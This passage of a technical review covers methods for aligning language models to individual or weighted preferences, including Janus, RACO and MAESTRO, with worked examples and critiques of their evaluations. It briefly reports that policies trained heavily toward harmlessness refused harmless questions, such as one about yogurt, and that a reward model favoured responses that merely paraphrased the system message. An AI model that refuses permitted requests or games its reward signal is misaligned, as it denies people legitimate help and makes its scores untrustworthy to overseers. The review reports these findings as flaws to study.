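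In the human test, Korean undergraduates compared Janus with three other models on 315 items each, using one randomly chosen system message per request. They could say that one response was better, that both were good or that both were poor. Janus won or tied in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct (Mistral's own assistant version of the same base model), 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4. Only ties in which both responses were good count towards these figures. (The paper's introduction gives lower rates and names GPT-4 Turbo as the third opponent, but the results section names GPT-4.)

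The rates include ties, so Janus may have beaten GPT-4 outright in fewer than two-thirds of the comparisons. If a fifth of them had been good ties, for instance, Janus would have won only 46% outright. With 315 comparisons, each rate also has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The automatic test used all 921 items. GPT-4 Turbo scored each response from 1 to 5 on each of the four rubrics, with the reference answer as an example of a 5.

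| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained only | 2.23 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 3.93 |
| GPT-4 | 4.10 |
| LLaMA 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| Janus, supervised on a third of the data | 4.14 |
| Janus, supervised on all the data | 4.17 |
| Janus, supervised on a third, then DPO | 4.24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.35 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 |

Most of Janus's improvement over the pretrained model came from supervised training. Applying DPO to the version trained on a third of the supervised data added 0.10 on a five-point scale. This is a small gain, but tripling the supervised data instead added only 0.03, which is 0.07 less than DPO added.

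The team also trained a reward model on the same kind of pairs and used it to pick the best of 64 responses from the version trained without DPO. This raised the score from 4.14 to 4.28. DPO achieved about 70% of that gain while generating one response instead of 64. The reward model tended to reward responses that just paraphrased the system message until the team trained it further on general helpfulness data.

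Training on varied preferences didn't make Janus worse at ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, Janus won 26.9% of the time after a correction for length. Mistral 7B Instruct won 17.1% and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct 22.9%.

### How much of the gain comes from reading the message?

Imitating GPT-4 Turbo was not enough by itself to score well on this benchmark. The team tested this by training four versions of Janus on the same requests. Two learned from generally helpful GPT-4 Turbo responses, one with no system message and one with a generic message, and scored 3.88 and 3.87, slightly below Mistral 7B Instruct. A third learned from the varied responses without seeing the system messages that had produced them, and scored 4.01. The fourth saw those messages as well, and scored 4.17.

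The varied responses therefore account for 0.13 of the improvement and the messages for another 0.16. The 0.13 gain is harder to interpret. A model trained without the messages couldn't learn which response suited which reader, but it could learn the detailed style that GPT-4 Turbo uses when given a paragraph of preferences. The reference answers have that style too. Janus's responses are also about as long as the references, and longer on average than those of Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

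Another experiment adds to this concern. When the team removed the system messages at test time, Janus's score fell only slightly, even though the judge still used rubrics written for those messages. Mistral 7B Instruct's score fell much more. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* presents Janus's small drop as a sign of robustness. The drop also suggests that a good response in Janus's usual style satisfies many of the rubrics, which would make the benchmark a rather imprecise measure of whether a model follows a particular preference.

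Janus varies its answers. The average overlap between its responses to the same request under three different messages was 0.23, compared with 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. But its responses would differ even under the same message, because the model samples words at random. A more direct test would check whether the response written for Marta fails Joel's rubric.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training data, test messages, references and rubrics, and then graded the answers. The human test only partly avoids this problem, because the students judged with the same references and rubrics. Annotators found that 22.8% of the rubrics didn't properly address their system message. The team removed only 24 items, so more than a quarter of the final benchmark must still have a reference answer that the annotators considered less than good. The scores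 are also not entirely stable. The paper lists GPT-4 at 4.10 in its main comparison and 4.27 in the ablation, a difference larger than the effect of DPO.

However, the judge gave LLaMA 3 70B Instruct 4.39, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo, so it did not simply favour its own family. The LLaMA model is ten times the size of Janus and had no training on the Multifaceted Collection. A larger general assistant could therefore already do this task better than the specialist.

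The training also helped in a fairer comparison, where both models had the same base. The team trained the pretrained LLaMA 3 8B on their data, and it outscored Meta's LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, a stronger assistant than Mistral's, on four of the benchmark's five parts. Its unweighted average was about 4.34, compared with 4.17 for Meta's model, which closes more than half of the gap to the 70B model.

Results from outside the team are less encouraging. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave fourteen models factual multiple-choice questions along with a relevant preference, such as one for concise answers. They considered only questions that a model had answered correctly without the preference. Janus failed to follow the preference in 16% of these cases, the highest rate of any model, while most others failed in 10% or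 fewer. If wrong answers also count as failures, the rate was 34% for Janus and 5% for GPT-4.1.

Okite and colleagues report that Janus failed to follow the preference 8% more often than Mistral 7B Instruct, and conclude that simple fine-tuning on preferences may not make a model robust. Both models came from the pretrained Mistral 7B, although the paper describes Janus as a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B Instruct, so the comparison is between two kinds of assistant training. When the prompt contained irrelevant preferences as well as a relevant one, Janus's rate of wrong answers went up by 20%, while the other models' rates stayed about the same. One plausible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote every training message to fit its request, so Janus had little chance to learn that a preference about holidays, say, has no bearing on a physics question.

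### Training on both sides of the same pair

Later methods have changed how the data is made. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) starts from a detailed scoring rubric and asks a strong "teacher" model to write responses that would earn different scores on it. Rubrics allow several levels of the same quality, whereas the system messages in Gallego's earlier work switched safety settings on or off.

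Suppose the rubric rewards absurd and unconventional writing and the task is a film review. The teacher writes one review, $y_1$, that should get an extremely high score and a plain one, $y_2$, that should get a low score. It also summarizes each combination of rubric and score in two or three sentences, and these summaries become the system messages $s_1$ and $s_2$. The model being trained never sees the rubric or the target score, only a system message such as an instruction to write in a clear and conventional style.

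Each pair of responses then enters the data twice. Under $s_1$ the absurd review is preferred to the plain one, and under $s_2$ the plain review is preferred to the absurd one. Janus's pairing rule uses only one preferred message per request, so a model could in principle memorize the winning response for each training request. Using both directions prevents that. If the gap in implicit reward between the two responses is $h$ regardless of the message, the DPO loss on the two records is

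$$-\log\sigma(h) - \log\sigma(-h) \;\geq\; 2\log 2 \approx 1.39$$

The minimum is at $h = 0$, where the model has no preference between the responses. A model that uses the message can reach a much lower loss, about 0.10 if the gap is 3 under $s_1$ and $-3$ under $s_2$.

Gallego first checked that the teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could write responses that matched a target score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the responses meant to score low averages of 14 and 23 out of 100, and those meant to score extremely high averages of 96 and 98. Gallego then fine-tuned five models of between 4 and 24 billion parameters on 900 examples, which covered four rubrics at three levels each.

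The same judge scored the models' answers. Gallego counted an answer as accurate if its score fell in the requested range, which was up to 40 for low, above 92.5 for extremely high, and anything in between for moderate. He also measured Spearman correlation, which is 1 if a higher requested level always goes with a higher judged score.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
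|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Rocinante 12B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Accuracy improved for every model. The correlations show that Qwen3 and Phi-4 could already write more absurdly or more plainly on request before this training, but often not to the requested degree. For example, they wrote fairly ornate text when asked for extremely ornate text. For these two models, training mostly corrected the degree.

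The judge came from a different company than the teachers, which avoids one of the problems with Janus's evaluation. But the test is much narrower. All four rubrics concern literary style, and one expands another. Gallego also tested the models with the same twelve combinations of rubric and level he had used in training. His results show that a model can learn twelve written settings from very little data, but not whether it would follow settings it wasn't trained on.

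Other successors have looked for easier ways to get system messages or new uses for the existing ones. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models*, note that public datasets often lack system messages and have licences that restrict commercial use, and that writing suitable messages by hand takes a lot of work. Their method, SysGen, generates the messages with open models instead of a proprietary one like GPT-4 Turbo. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, leave the language model unchanged and use Janus's preference pairs to train a small reward component that influences the choice of each word. *SyRuP* is therefore not a reward-model-free method, but its experiments include useful scores for newer models without this component.

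### Do current models still need this training?

General assistants such as LLaMA 3 70B Instruct and GPT-4.1 have been trained extensively to follow instructions, even if none of that training used the Multifaceted Collection. A stated preference is another instruction, so the better assistants can often follow it. In tests by Okite and colleagues, GPT-4.1 both followed the preference and answered correctly 95% of the time. Specialized training therefore has little room to improve a large model on questions of that kind when the prompt contains a short, relevant preference.

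Small models have more to gain. On Janus's benchmark, Kim and colleagues' full method raised the score of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters from 3.25 to 3.95, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion from 3.81 to 4.23, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion from 3.91 to 4.32. These scores aren't comparable with Janus's 4.17 because they came from a different judge, GPT-4o mini. The method combines the reward component with a second signal, which favours words that the system message makes more probable than a neutral message would. That signal needs no training, so we can't tell from these scores alone how much of the gain came from Janus's pairs. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether DPO on the same pairs would help these models as much.

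But users don't always state their preferences so conveniently. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user mentions a preference early in a conversation and later asks a question whose obvious answer would violate it. For instance, a user who has said they don't like jazz asks what to do in New Orleans.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, extended this idea with 100 synthetic users and 1,300 preferences. Their benchmark, RealPref, includes four ways of expressing a preference. The clearest is a direct statement. The second embeds the statement in a conversation about something else, and the third only implies the preference through tone or rhetorical questions. In the fourth, the preference emerges gradually from experiences the user describes over several conversations. They tested seven models, including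 GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to score the open-ended answers.

Scores were highest when users stated their preferences directly. They fell as the preferences became less explicit and as the conversation grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the maximum length, putting more of the unrelated text between the preference and the question lowered scores further. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did much better than the other models on open-ended questions, but their scores also fell the most as the task became harder, perhaps because the other models made little use of the preferences even when the task was easier. These results come from single runs with invented users. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

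Janus's training might not solve this problem, because it always places a complete description of the preference directly before the request. In RealPref, Guo, Li and colleagues found that it helped to add one sentence reminding the model to consider the user's past preferences. For the GPT-5 models at 142,000 tokens, the reminder did about as well as adding worked examples or retrieving the relevant parts of the conversation. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval was better.

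The reminder also helped with preferences that users had never expressed but that followed from ones they had. For example, someone who buys eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. With the reminder, every model outside the GPT-5 family scored higher on these inferred preferences than it had on expressed preferences without the reminder. One general sentence improved these models' answers without further training, so much of their earlier failure must have come from not using the preferences at all.

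## How does a model learn to follow numerical weights or scores?

A preference described in words can leave its degree unclear, and models in Gallego's tests often misjudged the degree. A user can specify it numerically with a target score, such as "helpfulness 5, harmlessness 3", or a weight vector, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful".

A target score describes the answer a user wants. Users choosing one need to know what kind of answer earns a 3 on that scale and whether any answer can meet all the targets at once. For example, no answer to a question about making explosives is likely to score 5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

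A weight vector describes priorities. Marta can decide that cost matters four times as much as emissions without knowing how any answer would score, and there is always a best answer for her weights. But she can't easily predict what that answer will look like, partly because it depends on the scale of each score. If emissions scores run from 0 to 100 and cost scores from 0 to 1, a weight of 20% on emissions far outweighs 80% on cost.

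Some trade-offs can't be reached with any weights. Suppose the only possible answers to the gearbox question score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on cost and emissions. All three are on the Pareto front, since none beats another on both scores. But with weights that sum to 1, the weighted total of (4, 4) is always 4, while the better of the other two always totals at least 5. A user who wants the balanced answer can't get it with weights, though a target score of 4 on each would describe it exactly. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that fixed weighted sums can find only the convex parts of a Pareto front. A policy that alternates between the first two answers would average 5 on each score, but every individual user would still get an extreme answer.

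### Training on target scores

SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) use supervised training. Developers score each training response on several attributes, add the scores to the prompt and train the model to reproduce that response. After training, users put the scores they want in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context takes its scores from reward models. It also accepts weights, which a separate function converts into target scores, but developers have to know each reward's range in advance.

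Neither method needs reinforcement learning, but a model trained to match one scorer's numbers may learn that scorer's quirks. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports a test of this in which reward models not used in training scored answers that several methods had already produced. Rewards-in-Context scored well below the methods based on reinforcement learning.

Controllable Preference Optimization, the method of Guo and colleagues, adds preference pairs. In its first stage, the model learns to reproduce responses whose prompts include labels such as "Helpfulness: 5", with the usual supervised loss $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid c, x)]$. The second stage uses DPO, but the targets help decide which response in each pair counts as preferred. If $p_i$ is a response's score on attribute $i$ and $c_i$ is the user's target, the response's total is

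$$R = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the user sets a target for attribute } i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the importance of attribute $i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for missing its target. For attributes without a target, higher values count as better.

For example, suppose Marta's short verdict, A, scores 1 for detail and 3 for helpfulness, and Joel's long discussion, B, scores 5 for both. With equal importance and no targets, B is preferred because its total is 5 and A's is 2. If the user sets a target of 1 for detail (with $\lambda = 1$), A's total is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ and B's is $0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times 5 = 0.5$, so A is now preferred. The model then trains on the relabelled pairs with the conditional DPO loss.

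GPT-4 provided the helpfulness and honesty scores. For harmlessness, Guo and colleagues combined human choices from an existing dataset with 3,000 harmful instructions of their own, each with four responses from models of varying safety. They trained Mistral 7B on 114,000 examples in the first stage and 120,000 pairs in the second. GPT-4 then scored the model's responses from 1 to 10 on a separate test for each attribute.

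| Training and target | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO, a variant of DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
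| Controllable, target matched to each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The model responds to its targets. Human raters gave the matched version 7.56, close to GPT-4's 7.69. But the matched version uses a different target for each test, so its average applies only if someone knows in advance which quality each request needs. With the same target for every test, the average is at most 6.71, which Curry-DPO reached on the same data without targets.

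The formula should also favour high scores on attributes without a target. But when only helpfulness had a target, set at 5, harmlessness fell to 3.37, well below the 5.14 of ordinary DPO. This may be because the dataset with the helpfulness and honesty scores contained no safety examples, so the model had few chances to learn that a very helpful answer should also be harmless.

### Putting weights in the prompt or in the parameters

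MO-ODPO (2025) trains one model on many weight vectors with an online form of DPO. Each training step has three parts, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes it:

1. The training program draws a weight vector at random and writes it into the prompt.
2. The policy writes two responses, and reward models score both on every objective.
3. The response with the higher weighted total becomes the preferred one in a standard DPO update.

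Suppose one response scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 80% on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, the first response wins by 0.78 to 0.48. With the weights reversed, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.42. Because the winner depends on the weights, the policy can learn what the numbers in the prompt mean. It couldn't learn this from a pair in which one response scored higher on both objectives, since that response would win under any weights.

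MO-ODPO therefore depends on how varied the model's responses are to begin with. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reimplemented it on Llama 2 7B, and the model's responses showed almost the same trade-off whatever the weights. Training for more epochs improved the responses slightly but did not widen the range of trade-offs. The paper attributes this failure to its own set-up, because the original experiments trained a larger model in full and did obtain a range.

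Panacea (2024) instead adjusts the model's parameters according to the user's weights, so the model doesn't have to interpret a phrase such as "80% harmless". It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to each layer. In Panacea, each objective has its own component in every layer's addition, and the user's weight vector sets the strength of each component. In the comparisons described below, Panacea trained on reward-model scores, but its conditioning mechanism would also work with DPO losses because it concerns only how the weights enter the model.

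### One DPO loss for each objective

Developers can collect separate preference pairs for each objective even when they have no reward model scores to add up for each response. One set of labels might indicate which summary is better, and another which is shorter. Each set gives an ordinary DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_i$, and the simplest way to use a weight vector $w$ is to minimize the weighted sum of these losses.

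The difficulty is gradient conflict, in which a training step that reduces the weighted sum of the losses increases one of them. The gradient $g_i$ of a loss is the direction of parameter change that increases that loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Conflict can occur when two gradients point in sufficiently different directions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, propose a correction called RACO, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method for training one network on several tasks. CAGrad considers every step within a certain distance of the plain weighted step and picks the one that does the most for whichever objective gains least. RACO adds a limit based on the user's weights. Each update works as follows:

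1. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each DPO loss and the plain weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
2. Find correction weights $p$, which are non-negative and sum to one, by minimizing

$$G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|, \qquad G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$$

3. Clip each correction weight so that it doesn't exceed the user's own weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$, and form $\tilde G = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$.
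4. Update the parameters with a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}\right)$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction relative to the plain step. For two objectives, the second step can be solved exactly with only a quadratic equation.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, user weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and $c = 0.9$. The plain weighted gradient is $(0.46, 0.18)$. Its inner product with each objective's gradient gives the rate at which that objective's loss falls. This rate is 0.46 for objective 1 and $-0.26$ for objective 2, so the plain step makes objective 2 worse.

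The correction weights are about $(0.23, 0.77)$, which strongly favours objective 2, the one that was losing. The user gave objective 2 a weight of only 0.3, so RACO clips the correction weights to $(0.23, 0.30)$.

| Update | Vector subtracted from the parameters | Progress on objective 1 | Progress on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted | (0.46, 0.18) | 0.46 | −0.26 |
| Corrected, without clipping | (0.17, 0.52) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
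| Corrected, with clipping | (0.43, 0.62) | 0.43 | 0.03 |

Without clipping, both objectives improve equally, even though the user cares more than twice as much about the first. Clipping keeps most of the progress on objective 1 without harming objective 2. Part of the advantage comes from taking a longer step. If we shorten the clipped step to the length of the plain one, it improves objective 1 by 0.28 and objective 2 by 0.02.

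Clipping doesn't always protect the less important objective. In a small example from Chen and colleagues, the user gives one objective a weight of only 0.05, and one clipped step raises its loss from 1.41 to 1.51. The plain step raises it to 1.47, while the unclipped correction lowers it to 1.39. However, the clipped step reduces the weighted sum the most, from 0.46 to 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the plain step and 0.44 for the unclipped correction.

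### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Write $\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i$ for the weighted sum of the losses. Chen and colleagues assume that the losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients don't change too abruptly, and that the learning rate is small enough. They prove that, over the first $T$ updates, the smallest squared length of the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_w$ is at most

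$$\frac{2}{1 - c^2} \cdot \frac{\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\, T}$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the starting parameters. This bound shrinks as $T$ grows, and the gradient of the weighted sum approaches zero. The main reason is that $c$ is less than 1. The correction is then always shorter than the plain step and can't cancel it, so the weighted sum keeps falling until its gradient vanishes.

Any point where training converges is Pareto-critical, meaning no small change to the parameters would improve every objective to first order. Such a change would also reduce the weighted sum, which is impossible to first order where the gradient of that sum is zero. A second theorem shows that, with two objectives, clipping never weakens the guaranteed decrease in the weighted sum at each step and usually strengthens it.

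A Pareto-critical point may not be Pareto-optimal, because a better point may exist further away. The proof also assumes exact gradients over all the data, but in practice training estimates them from small batches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

More importantly, plain weighted DPO is also meant to reach a point where the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_w$ is zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect RACO to end at a better trade-off. Any advantage must come from the path RACO takes, from stopping before convergence, or from reaching a different one of the many points where the gradient is zero. In the small example, 100 plain steps brought the weighted sum down to 0.20, slightly lower than RACO's 0.22. But the less important objective had a loss of 2.87 after the plain steps and 2.19 after RACO's, so RACO had sacrificed it less.

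### How well RACO works

In the first experiment, the objectives were the quality and conciseness of summaries of forum posts. People had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one was automatically labeled more concise, so training used no learned scorer. In 60% of the dataset's 92,858 examples, the better summary was the longer one.

When two objectives prefer opposite responses in a pair, their DPO gradients on that pair point in exactly opposite directions, so every step that helps one objective hurts the other. RACO can help only because each batch contains many pairs, whose gradients differ.

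Chen and colleagues compared RACO with plain weighted DPO and with AMoPO, which also uses no reward model. They measured how strongly each model's probabilities favoured the right summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama 3.1 8B on quality, but only RACO also improved it on conciseness. RACO also had the best set of trade-offs across five weightings, both for this model and for Qwen3 4B. In a similar experiment on quality and faithfulness, two judge models scored newly written summaries, and RACO again did best, especially when the weights were very unequal.

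The results on safety are more mixed. Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 then judged RACO's answers against those of the two other methods, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight match-ups, with win rates between 53% and 77%. With equal weights, its win rates were between 47% and 71%, and it lost three of the eight. When harmlessness had most of the weight, its win rate was as low as 43%. The other methods were sometimes more harmless at that setting, but they were then much less helpful.

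The reported win rates all match fractions of 166, which suggests that the test used 166 prompts. The margin of error would then be about eight percentage points, so several of RACO's narrow wins and losses could be due to chance.

Changing the weights doesn't necessarily change an answer much. Chen and colleagues show how two RACO models, with harmlessness weights of 0.8 and 0.5, answered someone who had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended it hadn't happened. Both advised the person to apologize, listen and take responsibility, and their answers differed mainly in tone.

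RACO also needs tuning, since the best value of $c$ ranged from 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models to 0.8 for the base models. Because the developers fix the user's weights before training, every new weighting requires another training run and another copy of the model. The five weightings in the summary experiments took five runs for each base model.

### What a weight means without a reward model

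RACO and plain weighted DPO apply the user's weights to losses, while methods with reward models apply them to rewards, so the two approaches can favor different answers.

Suppose labellers compare the two gearbox answers on each objective separately. On cost, A is better by a reward gap of 1. On emissions, B is better by a gap of 5. A user wants 80% cost and 20% emissions. Weighting the rewards gives

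$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2$$

so B should win. Weighted DPO never sees the size of the gaps, only the choices. Its loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward predicts the weighted share of choices that A wins:

$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.586$$

This corresponds to a gap of 0.35 in favour of A. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, weighting the rewards makes the trained model produce B 88% of the time, while weighting the losses makes it produce A 97% of the time.

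Putting an 80% weight on the cost loss acts like training on a pooled dataset in which 80% of the choices concern cost. The method therefore ignores how strongly people feel, as pooled training does. RACO's correction doesn't solve this because, by its theorem, training still leads to a point where the gradient of the same weighted loss is zero. Weighting rewards has a different problem, because the result depends on scales that the user doesn't see.

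MODPO (multi-objective DPO), the method of *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, recovers the weighted reward with the help of reward models. With two objectives, the policy's implicit reward should equal $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$. Pairs labelled for objective 1 reveal only $r_1$, so MODPO solves for it:

$$r_1(y_w) - r_1(y_l) = \frac{1}{w_1}\Big[\Delta \hat r_\theta - w_2\big(r_2(y_w) - r_2(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

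Here $\Delta \hat r_\theta$ is the difference in the policy's implicit reward between the two responses, and $r_2$ comes from a reward model trained on the other objective's pairs. Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss. In the gearbox example, the loss is lowest at the correct gap of $-0.2$.

MODPO therefore avoids reinforcement learning but still needs reward modelling, and it trains a separate policy for each weight vector. Chen and colleagues write that different weightings also require different reward models, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* describes the reward models as reusable. The second description fits the formula better because $r_2$ doesn't depend on the weights.

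AMoPO (adaptive multi-objective preference optimization, 2025) needs neither reward models nor a reference model. It optimizes several preference losses at once and adjusts their balance during training. Chen and colleagues consider it the closest method to RACO, but point out that it still minimizes a weighted combination of losses and does not specifically address conflicting gradients. In their experiments, they trained AMoPO separately for each weighting, as they did with RACO.

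### One model for every weighting

*Which Preferences to Train On?* introduces MAESTRO, which uses PPO to train one model to follow any weight vector written in its prompt. Reward models score every response. MAESTRO's main contribution concerns which weight vectors to train on.

Earlier methods draw weight vectors from a fixed distribution, often a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each objective. With two objectives, $\mathrm{Dir}(5,5)$ gives mostly balanced weights, $\mathrm{Dir}(0.5,0.5)$ gives mostly extreme ones, and $\mathrm{Dir}(1,1)$ makes all weightings equally likely. Training maximizes the average reward over these draws, so the model can perform poorly on rare but difficult weightings.

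For example, suppose 90% of the sampled weightings are easy and 10% are hard. One policy earns a reward of 5 on the easy weightings and 4 on the hard ones, for an average of 4.9. Another earns 6 and 3, for an average of 5.7. The second policy has the higher average reward, although it is worse on the hard weightings.

MAESTRO treats the choice of weightings as a game against an adversary:

$$\max_\theta\, \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

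where $J_w$ is the average weighted reward that the policy earns when its prompt contains $w$. The adversary starts with all weightings equally likely, and each round of training has two parts:

1. The policy answers eight prompts, each with weights drawn from the current distribution. The program estimates how each Dirichlet parameter affects the weighted reward and updates it by $\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta \hat g_i}$, where $\hat g_i$ is the estimated effect. Weightings that the policy serves badly become more common.
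2. The policy answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO updates it on the reward models' scores.

MAESTRO chooses weightings using a smoothed version of each response's rank within the batch instead of its raw reward. Adding a constant to every reward on one objective therefore doesn't change its choice, so it doesn't have that problem of the max-min rule. But a low score on a weighting doesn't show that the policy could do better. Some weightings may just be hard to satisfy, and the adversary could direct training toward them for little benefit.

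The researchers tested the three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Mostly balanced weights worked best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst for humour and helpfulness, where the model offered only a narrow range of trade-offs. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs of objectives. In earlier experiments with MO-ODPO, the best Dirichlet parameter also depended on the benchmark. It was 1.0 on one and 0.7 on another, and changing it had opposite effects on the two.

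The main comparison used Llama 2 7B. The table shows results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Hypervolume is the area of objective space that a method's trade-offs cover, measured from a common worst point. The next column gives each method's weighted reward at the weighting where it performs worst.

| Method | How it serves different weightings | Hypervolume | Worst weighted reward | GPU hours |
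|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate PPO runs | One model for each weighting | not in the table of scores | not in the table of scores | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | Merges one model per objective | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | Merges models trained on mixed objectives | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores in the prompt | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.12 |
| Panacea | Weights in the parameters | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
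| MAESTRO | Weights in the prompt | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.95 |

The separate PPO runs took about 9.3 GPU hours for each of the eleven weightings. MAESTRO therefore served every weighting with roughly the GPU hours PPO needed for one. The reward models were ready-made, so these figures don't include training them or collecting their data.

On summaries, with brevity and faithfulness as the objectives, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume by a very small margin, but Panacea and Bone Soups had higher average weighted reward. Bone Soups also did better than MAESTRO when each was judged on its worst weighting. The two reward models' scores showed little systematic conflict, so there was little trade-off for any method to learn.

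The experiments also show the risk of relying on reward models. When harmlessness had a high weight on HH-RLHF, policies refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them low scores. This problem affected every method compared. On BeaverTails, where most refusals are appropriate, MAESTRO still outperformed the other methods under the new reward models.

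Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, found that putting the weights in the parameters worked better than putting them in the prompt. Their method, LambdaMix, trains one LoRA adapter for each objective and adds them together in the user's proportions:

$$W(w) = W_0 + \frac{a}{r} \sum_i w_i B_i A_i$$

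$W_0$ is a frozen layer of the original model, $B_i A_i$ is the adapter for objective $i$, $r$ is its rank and $a$ is a scaling constant. In each training step, the mixed model generates a group of responses, and reward functions score them on every objective. The weights that set the mixture also determine how much each objective counts in the update. Unlike the merging methods in the table, LambdaMix trains its adapters together, so they learn from responses generated under many mixtures.

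For Qwen3.5 9B, changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness score over a range of 1.93 points and its harmlessness score over 1.98. For the model that read its weights from the prompt, the ranges were only 0.30 and 0.38. Among eleven settings, raising an objective's weight lowered its score five times for the prompt-conditioned model and once for LambdaMix. LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume on all three Qwen models, but on Olmo 3 7B a method that selects among separately trained adapters did better.

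Karouzos and Aletras didn't test MAESTRO, whose adversary might have helped the prompt-conditioned model. The two papers reached opposite results when comparing prompts with parameters, since MAESTRO beat Panacea. But Panacea and LambdaMix use different adapter designs, and the papers used different base models, so neither result shows which way of supplying weights is better. A developer can also combine the predictions of separately trained models as they generate each word, without changing their parameters.

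### Can one model serve every weighting without a reward model?

| Method | Condition | Learned scorer | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable Preference Optimization | Target scores | GPT-4 labels much of the data | One |
| Rewards-in-Context | Target scores, or weights converted to them | Reward models label the data | One |
| MO-ODPO | Weights | Reward models label new responses during training | One |
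| MAESTRO, LambdaMix | Weights | Reward models score new responses during training | One |
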